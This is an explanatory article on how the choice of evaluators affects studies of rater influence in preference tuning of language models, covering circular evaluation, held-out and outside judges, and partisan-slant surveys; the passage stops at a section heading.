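# Who judges the result when different groups of people train a language model

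## How studies of rater influence work, and why the judge matters

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. After this training, it can continue almost any document, but it will not reliably answer a question, or answer it politely. Developers therefore add a stage called preference tuning, in which people judge the model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer those people preferred.

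People disagree about what a good answer is, sometimes along lines of politics, sex, age or ethnicity. A rater-influence study tests how this disagreement affects the finished model. Researchers vary who gives the training feedback, keep everything else as equal as they can, and measure how the resulting models differ. This measurement requires a judge, and choosing one is awkward because the easiest people to ask are those who gave the feedback, and their opinions have already shaped the model.

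### From ratings to a changed model

In an invented example, two groups of people, A and B, each tune their own copy of the same model. One of the training questions comes from a woman who wants to quit her job but doesn't have another lined up. The model drafts two answers. One tells her, in three sentences, to stay until she has an offer. The other says she sounds worn out and then goes through her options at length. Most of group A pick the short answer, and most of group B pick the long one.

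Preference tuning starts with collecting choices like these. Raters may pick the better of two answers, rank several, or score each one on a scale. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt (the text a user sends to the model). The result was InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

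The instructions raters receive also vary. The 3,603 annotators behind the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to judge by their own opinion, not an outside rubric. Ouyang and colleagues told their few dozen contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers.

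There are two common ways to turn the raters' choices into a training signal. The older one uses a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which answer the raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement-learning stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that stage, the reward model scored answers in place of the contractors, who had not read them.

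The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can leave out the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Its appeal is largely practical. A reliable reward model is hard to train, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and a poor one can do a lot of damage later. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training.

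The choice of route matters little to the question of who should judge, because both routes have the same objective, which is to fit the recorded preferences closely without drifting too far from the original model. A reward model does have the advantage that researchers can test it by itself. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) did this with opinion questions and found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some social groups over those of others.

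After tuning, the A-model will probably give short, firm advice even on matters that nobody in group A rated, such as a dispute with a landlord, while the B-model will commiserate first. Neither route records why raters preferred an answer. Group A may have chosen the short answer because it was sound advice or because they dislike reading, and the data would look the same either way. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests a way to remove biases that raters share, such as biases about length or formatting. For one of the two datasets, the researchers planted the biases themselves so that they would know how much there was to remove, which nobody knows with real raters.

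### The parts of a study

A rater-influence study needs at least two trainer groups, meaning the people whose ratings or choices train a given model. It also needs one model per group, a set of test prompts that all the models answer, and an outcome measure. The measure may be an average score on some scale, or a win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers a given model. It may also be a count of how often two models answer differently, which involves no preference.

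For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers from a common pool of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs on gender-related topics. The ratings covered five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. To compare women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White participants with Black participants, the researchers tuned a separate model on each subgroup's ratings with DPO. They used an equal number of ratings from each subgroup so that no model had more data to learn from, and they did this for seven base models. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored the results. By its scores, the models tuned on liberals' feedback were about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness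 than those tuned on conservatives' feedback.

Researchers can also study rater influence with simulated raters. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic feedback from Pew Research Center surveys of Democrats and Republicans. One copy of each model received feedback from a simulated audience that was 90 percent Democratic, and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. The training questions and candidate answers were the same for both. On 160 survey questions not used in training, the paired copies chose different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model family.

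Some of that gap may be noise. Two copies of a model can differ through chance in the training process, and Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs on identical feedback to measure how much. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because in all five runs for each model family, the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

### The circularity

Groups A and B then evaluate the finished models. In a matched evaluation, each group scores only the model it trained. For example, group A might give its model 8 out of 10.

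The A-model was trained on group A's ratings, so a high score from group A shows that the model learned what the group likes and applied it to new questions. The score does not show that the model is better by other standards, such as whether its career advice is sound, whether its facts are right, or whether anyone outside group A would want it. An 8 from group A is not necessarily a better result than a 7 from group B, because group A may rate more generously.

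The score of 8 still carries some information, because training can fail to produce a model that satisfies even the people who tuned it. But the score is evidence that the model learned those people's taste, which doesn't establish its quality.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes the same problem in a commercial setting, where some companies sell training data to AI developers and also publish rankings of the developers' models. If the same annotators do both jobs, models may score well "simply because they cater to the annotators' biases". This can happen without bad faith, because annotators form expectations while writing the training data and then apply them when grading. Ouyang and colleagues likewise relied mainly on their own contractors to evaluate InstructGPT. They acknowledged the procedure's limits, saying that it fitted the model to the preferences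 of "a specific group of people".

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do nearly the same job, since both score how good a text is. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but maintains that neither tool can replace the other. This is because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Group A's approval was the target in training, so it is a poor measure of the trained model.

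A study can be circular even without human evaluators. In the synthetic study, one collection of surveys supplied both the training feedback and the measure of which answers count as Democratic or Republican. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their main analysis tests whether the effect carries over to new questions, a weaker test than whether it carries over to a new source of data.

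### Where a group's standards get back in

Bringing in a different judge helps less than one might expect, because a group's standards can still enter the evaluation through the evaluators, the wording of the scale, or the people who validate an automated judge.

Replacing group A's members with strangers as judges changes little if the strangers come from the same population and share its tastes. Any panel has tastes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found that a model's rank could shift substantially with the age of the people judging it, so choosing a mostly young panel would also mean choosing whose standard to apply.

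The wording of the scale is easier to overlook. In the invented case, asking evaluators to score how "supportive" each answer is favors the B-model, while asking how "direct" it is favors the A-model. Ali and colleagues gave their human raters a definition of toxicity based on rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. They gave GPT-4o-mini almost the same definition and told it to act as a "fairness and safety researcher". Keeping the definition consistent made sense because the researchers wanted to test the quality they had trained for. But someone who finds condescension more toxic than swearing, for example, had no way to express that view in either the training ratings or the evaluation.

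Researchers do not reliably keep a rating scale the same when language models replace human annotators. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, traced how studies used one well-known test of text summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies that replaced the annotators with language models used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency.

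The people who validate an automated judge are the least visible. A language-model judge is a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers, and researchers usually justify it by showing that it agrees with humans. Ali and colleagues had two human experts assess 50 responses, and the experts and GPT-4o-mini agreed 85 percent of the time. If the two checkers in the invented case belonged to group A, they would approve a judge that favours short, firm answers. That judge would then favour the A-model, even though nobody from group A would appear among the evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues raise the general objection that agreement with human judgments supports an automated judge only if those judgments were sound, and that researchers have often collected them under vague or inconsistent instructions.

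### Designs that loosen the circle

Held-out raters are evaluators who gave none of the training feedback, though they may come from the same population as those who did. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate set of contractors through the same vendors and found that they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The model is therefore unlikely to have just learned the quirks of 40 people. The result is much weaker evidence of how people with different values would judge the model, and the researchers called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

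In a crossed design, every evaluator group judges the models of every trainer group. Groups A and B would each score both the A-model and the B-model, which allows a comparison that a matched evaluation does not. Bansal and Maini simulated a small version in which two commercial language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for rival annotation companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of an open model, Mistral, on each set of answers, rather than on preferences. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both copies, and each favoured the copy trained on its own answers more than the other judge did.

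Blinding means keeping evaluators from knowing which group trained the model they judge. Without it, members of group A might favour the A-model out of loyalty, regardless of its answers. Törnberg and colleagues say their own work still lacks a blinded choice experiment, since they did not test whether differences between the two tuned models' answers would lead users to choose one over the other.

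Two terms from measurement theory apply to all these designs. Reliability is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Suppose group A gives the A-model an 8 today and an 8 again next month. The score would be reliable, and it would also be valid as a measure of what group A likes. But it might be worthless as a measure of good career advice, and repeating the rating would not reveal that. The choice of judge therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure, and researchers disagree about that.

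One view is that the group that trained a model should judge it, because a model meant for particular people should meet their standards. Another is that outsiders should judge it, because only they can tell whether the model has learned anything beyond its trainers' tastes. Some researchers use a single language model to judge every model, which at least applies one standard to them all. Others compare the models with opinion surveys, or with principles that members of the public helped to write, so that the standard does not depend on who is evaluating. Still others would rather measure performance, such as factual accuracy and whether people complete their tasks with the models, than ask anyone which answer they like.

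## The case for judgment by the training group

Suppose developers tune a model for group B, whose members like long, sympathetic answers. The developers want to know whether the model gives group B what it likes, and group B is the authority on that. A panel of career advisers could score the answers instead, but if an adviser marks the model down for spending a paragraph on sympathy, the developers learn about the adviser's taste rather than group B's.

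The argument from preference authority is that if alignment means fitting a model to the preferences of particular people, those people know best whether it fits, and any other judge brings in someone else's values. On this view, it is circular but reasonable for the same people to train and judge the model, just as it is reasonable for a tailor to ask the customer he measured whether the suit fits.

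The argument depends on what the developers were aiming for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several possible aims: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show they want), informed preferences, interests and values. Group B is almost by definition the authority on whether the model satisfies its revealed preferences, but it may not be the authority on whether the model serves its interests, since people sometimes like answers that serve them badly.

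The case for asking group B doesn't need every assumption of the preference-based approach, which critics think promises too much. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) attributes three assumptions to that approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists of maximizing preference satisfaction, and that fitting models to preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. A developer who promised the group a model it would like can ask whether it likes the model without holding that liking is all that matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) leaves room for this position because it separates learning what each user prefers from learning how to assist someone in light of those preferences. Group B could remain the authority on its own preferences while the principles of good assistance came from elsewhere.

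### How well others can guess

Group B's authority would matter less if outsiders could reliably predict what it likes. Several recent studies suggest that language models, at least, are poor at this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer 39 percent of the time and the plain one 42 percent, and called the rest about equal. A language-model judge given the stored facts predicted only 59.6 percent of the clear preferences and chose the personalized answer much more often than the users did.

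Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 people about a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. The users found nine kinds of error that the automated tests had missed, such as overstating what a user already knew. When the researchers used language models to predict the users' satisfaction, the models never beat always guessing the most common rating. Giving a model examples of a person's past judgments may not help much either. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models given these examples did not significantly outperform always guessing that person's most frequent label.

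These results count against language models as stand-ins, but human outsiders might do better. People's tastes also overlap. A reward model built for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was trained on some participants' judgments and correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the clear preferences of participants left out of its training. So the recipient of an answer has some authority that is hard to replace, but other people's judgments help considerably to predict what that person will like.

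None of these users had trained the model they were judging. Their authority came from the fact that the answers were for them. The argument therefore supports judgment by the people a model is meant to serve, and it supports judgment by the trainers only when they are the same people. In the best-known example of trainers as judges, most of the trainers were not people the model was meant to serve.

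### InstructGPT and its contractors

The contractors who trained InstructGPT also did its main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size, 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. When the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4 percent of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

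By the standard of preference authority, this was a clear success with the people whose preferences were used in training. Ouyang and colleagues distinguished that success from alignment with "human values", since the preferences came mostly from the contractors and the researchers themselves. They also said they were not claiming that contractors, researchers or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

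The contractors were an odd group to treat as authorities, however. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that these inferences could be wrong. The contractors' judgments also reflected more than their own tastes, because the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels, wrote their instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The brief also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The 85 percent therefore partly measures how well InstructGPT met OpenAI's brief as the contractors understood it. Annotators who apply a client's brief have less authority than people who say what they want for themselves.

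The check with held-out raters made it unlikely that InstructGPT had just learned individual quirks. These raters took no screening test, so the check doesn't depend on the researchers' selection of like-minded contractors. They agreed with one another in 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent for the training contractors.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on the reward model. They split the training contractors into five groups, trained the model on the rankings of four, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9 percent on the group left out, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4 percent on contractors whose rankings were used in training. Including a group's rankings in training therefore improved predictions of its choices by less than three percentage points.

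Neither test can detect a standard that the whole pool shares, such as a habit of rewarding cautious, thorough answers. The contractors' high agreement doesn't rule out such a standard, since people also agree when they share a bias. The five groups all came from one workforce, so the small drop between them is weak evidence about groups that researchers pick because they expect them to differ.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that different groups can adapt to their own preferences and use themselves. This fits the authority argument better, because the trainers, users and judges could then be the same people. The researchers also warned that such models might still affect everyone else.

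Anthropic still uses hired workers to train and evaluate its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes engaging workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The passage lists training and evaluation work together and doesn't specify whether the same people do both. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that its training data came partly from data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. In April 2026, Anthropic added a largely qualitative section on users' experiences to its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Asking users is closer to what preference authority recommends than asking contractors to imagine what users would say.

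### Judging a statement made from one's own opinion

The case for letting the people concerned judge is stronger in a study of political agreement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that could write a statement a divided group would accept. They recruited people in the United Kingdom, put them in small groups and had each person write a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model then drafted 16 statements that tried to reconcile the opinions, and a reward model predicted from each person's opinion how much they would agree with each draft. The system picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement, and the group members rated it from 1 to 7.

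The people whose opinions the statement was supposed to reconcile also judged it. Bakker and colleagues criticized earlier work on summarizing opinions for relying on "third-party" evaluations, in which outsiders decide whether a summary makes sense given the opinions. An outsider can judge that well without knowing whether the person who wants a lower speed limit would accept the compromise.

Participants preferred the model's statements to those of language models that were only prompted, with no extra training, more than 70 percent of the time. They also rated the statements against the opinions of others in their group. On average, they preferred the statements 78 percent of the time, and they preferred their favorite statement to their favorite opinion 65 percent of the time. The comparison with opinions slightly favors the model, because participants were not aiming for agreement when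 they wrote their opinions.

The researchers tested whether high ratings just meant that the model wrote pleasant, reasonable-sounding prose that anyone would endorse. They left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, without saying so, then had everyone rate it. Those left out agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The model was evidently using the particular opinions it received, and the test worked only because the people who held those opinions were the judges.

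The study also avoids much of the circularity of InstructGPT's evaluation. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, so the people who judged the final model had not supplied its training ratings. They had the authority to judge the result because the statement was about their own views. This arrangement is better than a matched evaluation when it is feasible, though it shows only whether people agree. The researchers had not trained the model for factual accuracy, and they cautioned that people could endorse a statement that misled them.

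### Whether there is a preference to report

All of this assumes that people have preferences for the ratings to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and annotators who have to score an answer will likewise give a score whether or not they have a preference.

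Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may be different next time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task. The rest are genuine preferences, though some are still unsettled.

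They looked for signs of each kind in two existing datasets, PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20 percent unless a few consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

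In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, a person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57 percent of these as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. These percentages cover only pairs that the researchers had already picked out as inconsistent, so they don't mean that over half of all ratings are non-attitudes.

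In PluriHarms, wording affected the ratings. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors weren't random, so averaging over more raters would not remove them. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of this may be because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a difference between a model trained by liberals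 and one trained by conservatives is unlikely to arise just because one side rates more carelessly.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty annotators each chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to notice the switch 91 percent of the time, and often defended the answer they had rejected. This shows that people keep poor track of their choices about unfamiliar text. It's weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and some explanations still matched the answer the person had originally chosen.

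People judge more consistently when their preference is strong. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 of their comparisons after three days and favored the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Even the overall 68 percent can reflect a fairly steady preference, because someone who picks their usual favorite four times out of five will choose the same answer in two sittings only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), if ties are set aside.

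Ghafouri and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But they reject the objection that better statistical models of noise would be enough, because a rating that reflects no underlying preference needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They also argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

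The objection is no reason to give the job to anyone else, because outsiders also make up ratings on the spot. Wu found a related weakness in language-model judges. Many corrected a calm misstatement of their earlier choice but gave way when the experimenter pressed them. The objection does limit the training group's authority to matters on which it has a view. Group B may know very well that it wants sympathy after a bad week at work, but it has no special standing on the best reply to "Hello" if its members don't care.

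Repeating some items in a matched evaluation would expose non-attitudes, though not a steady habit such as picking whichever answer looks more thorough. Bakker and colleagues had every participant rate each statement twice and dropped the least consistent raters from the reward model's training data. Group B could likewise judge a few of its old comparisons again, so that researchers could compare its score for the B-model with how often its members give the same judgment twice.

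## The case for judgment by people outside the training group

If the developers release the B-model to everybody, most of its users will have had no part in training it. Some will be members of group A, who find two paragraphs of sympathy tiresome when they want to know whether to quit their jobs. Group B's approval is almost no evidence of how well the model serves people outside the group.

The argument for outside judges starts from this difference between trainers and users, which also existed between InstructGPT's contractors and OpenAI's customers. If a model exists to serve its users, it should be judged by how well it serves them.

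Outsiders' approval is also better evidence of a model's quality than the training group's approval. Nobody tuned the A-model to please group B, so group B's praise is less likely than group A's to result from the tuning alone. If two groups that usually disagree both prefer the A-model, their agreement is stronger evidence than either group's approval of its own model. It still isn't proof, since both groups may share a weakness, such as a liking for confident answers.

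### Choosing a model for other people

Researchers can test whether one group's choice serves others badly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening question, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The participants included American and British samples that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

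Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate some people choosing a model on behalf of others. They drew a panel of participants, selected the model that the panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited a wider population.

They drew panels in seven ways. Four used 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample. The other three used 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. They scored each panel's choice by how four populations rated it: the whole national sample, everyone who was not male, everyone who was not white, and everyone under 45. Because any one panel might score well by chance, they drew many panels of each kind and compared the whole spread of results.

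They compared the kinds of panel using a test called first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of panel dominates another if, for any minimum level of satisfaction, such as an average rating of 60, it is at least as likely to choose a model that clears that minimum. If F(t) is the probability of a result no better than t, the dominant panel's F(t) is never higher than the other's. This test is stricter than comparing averages, because a panel with a higher average could still be more likely to make a terrible choice.

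Panels of 100 people from the whole sample appeared to dominate smaller ones. In the United States, they also dominated panels of 100 men when the researchers measured the whole sample's welfare. Panels from a single group tended to choose models that served people outside the group less well.

In one exception, all-white panels appeared to serve the American sample as a whole better than representative panels did, but they left non-white people worse off. Including outsiders in an evaluation therefore does little for them if researchers then average their scores with everyone else's, because the average can hide harm to the outsiders.

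No model satisfied everybody either. A participant who saw the most popular model alongside three others had a 45 percent chance of rating it highest. That is well above the 25 percent expected from random choice, but people still usually preferred another model, and the figure could only be lower if they chose among all 21.

These panels only chose among finished models. Kirk and colleagues say that an ideal experiment would train models on feedback from, for example, 100 American men and measure how well those models served American women. That was beyond the scope of their study, though other researchers have since trained models on PRISM's ratings. The losses in the simulation are a poor guide to the losses from training, because choosing a model and training one could have quite different effects. A panel of men can only pick a model that some developer has already built, whereas training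 on their feedback could produce a model unlike any a developer would have built. Feedback from 100 people might also barely change a model.

The simulation is also slightly circular, because the researchers drew the panels from the same participants whose ratings scored the panels' choices. A representative panel therefore included some of the women who would judge its choice, while an all-male panel included none. This probably inflates the representative panels' scores somewhat, and using new evaluators would remove the advantage.

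Another difficulty that Kirk and colleagues raise is that groups may differ in what they talk about as well as in what they like. A panel that mostly asks about travel will choose a model that is good on travel. Different topics can't fully explain disagreement, though. The researchers found that participants who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently.

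### What one person's feedback costs another

If outsiders can lose from other people's choices, it would help to measure how much. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a measure that they call the participation alignment externality. An externality, in economics, is a cost or benefit that one person's action has for somebody else. To find the externality of Ann's feedback on Bob, one compares a model trained on everyone's feedback with a model trained on everyone's except Ann's:

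Ann's externality on Bob = Bob's benefit from the model trained with Ann − Bob's benefit from the model trained without her

Bob's benefit is how much better the model's choices suit him than a random pick between two answers would. It is positive if Ann's feedback helped him and negative if it hurt him.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define the measure between individuals and leave open whether their framework could limit the effect of one demographic group on another. But the same subtraction makes sense for groups. If group B gives a 6 to a model trained on feedback from both groups A and B, and a 7 to a model trained without group A's feedback, then group A's feedback has lowered group B's rating by one point. Questioning group A would not reveal this, which is perhaps the strongest reason for asking outsiders.

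The researchers calculated these effects for 2,387 of the annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They used each person's choices to estimate their preferences, as weights on 15 features of an answer, and then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of combining everyone's preferences. The standard method, which pools all the feedback without regard to who gave it, left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked answers at random.

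All of these annotators gave feedback, so being in the training group did not guarantee that the model would serve them. A good average score, whether from the trainers or the public, can hide people for whom the training went badly.

When Wojtowicz and colleagues protected such people by setting a minimum benefit for everyone, the average benefit fell, and it fell further as they raised the minimum. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for the drop. Including them made the result worse for everyone else, so a protected minority can also impose an externality on the majority.

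These results come from calculations on estimated preferences, and the researchers did not train a language model to check them. The externality estimates are also unreliable. When the researchers split each annotator's choices randomly in half and estimated the externalities twice, the two sets correlated at only 0.39. The correlation was 0.90 in a separate dataset about allocating kidneys, where people had made about 480 comparisons each instead of 57, so a lack of data may explain much of the problem. For now, the method provides stronger evidence that pooled feedback can harm some people than it does about whose feedback harmed whom.

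### Which outsiders to ask

Almost everyone is outside the training group, and different outsiders judge models differently. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how often each beat the others in participants' ratings, then repeated the ranking for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. Meta's small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral's rose seven among those from Africa.

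Some of this movement is surely chance. The dataset has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, with support spread fairly evenly across the top ten models. With very small samples, almost any model could come near the top. They point out that samples this small are not unusual in human evaluations of language models. A few dozen outsiders may thus be enough to keep trainers from being the only judges of their own model, but too few to determine which model is better.

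Petrova and colleagues recruited far more people for their HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages for at least three turns, then said which was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

People's preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

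A shift of two or three places may not mean much, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age gap may partly reflect what younger and older people like to discuss. Even so, researchers who train models on liberals and conservatives will naturally look for judges from both sides, and if they recruit only young adults, they could miss age, a bigger source of disagreement. Politics might matter more than age for political questions, because HUMAINE's most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking, where party loyalty matters less.

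Petrova and colleagues conclude that evaluations need large and demographically varied panels. They all work for Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants. This commercial interest is a reason to check their analysis, which others can do because they have released their data. However, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a university-led project that also recruited through Prolific.

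### When political opponents agree

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest test of agreement between opposed groups. In 2025 they collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. The respondents compared answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked which of the two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

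Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports how respondents judged answers from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. When the researchers averaged over all respondents, models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

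The Democrats' judgment is more informative than the Republicans'. A Republican who calls an answer left-leaning may only be measuring its distance from his own opinions. If Democrats did the same, they would call that answer neutral or even too conservative. Because Democrats also saw a left lean, the finding is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so the size of the lean still depends on who is judging.

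In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents again saw a left lean in every model except Gemini, and the strongest in Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Agreement was somewhat weaker, as Democrats saw a left slant in only three of the five models. Hall wants the public to judge bias partly because he distrusts companies that use their own models to grade themselves for it.

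In the later round of surveys, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted than to answers that leaned their own way. If that holds generally, a model tuned to please one party's members might please them less than a neutral model would. But part of the pattern could come from people calling an answer unslanted because they liked it. The first study offers firmer evidence because the researchers changed the answers by instructing models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the new answers less biased, better and more trustworthy.

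However, outsiders can judge only the answers they see, and researchers shape those answers. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put political questions to newer models for *The Washington Post*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. That fits the survey respondents' view of Gemini, which is reassuring because the methods differed. But *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that much of ChatGPT's measured lean depended on the test's instructions. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent without a 30-word limit, and to 34 percent without any of the *Post*'s standing instructions. A model will struggle to give both sides of an issue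 like abortion in 30 words. PRISM limited its models to 50 words, so its participants were also judging brief answers that ordinary users might never receive.

None of these surveys shows what caused the left lean. The respondents judged commercial models whose raters they knew nothing about, and the lean could come from the raters, the text the model first learned from, or company policy. To trace it to the raters, researchers would have to show outsiders models that differ only in who trained them.

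### Whether outsiders know enough, and whether it is their business

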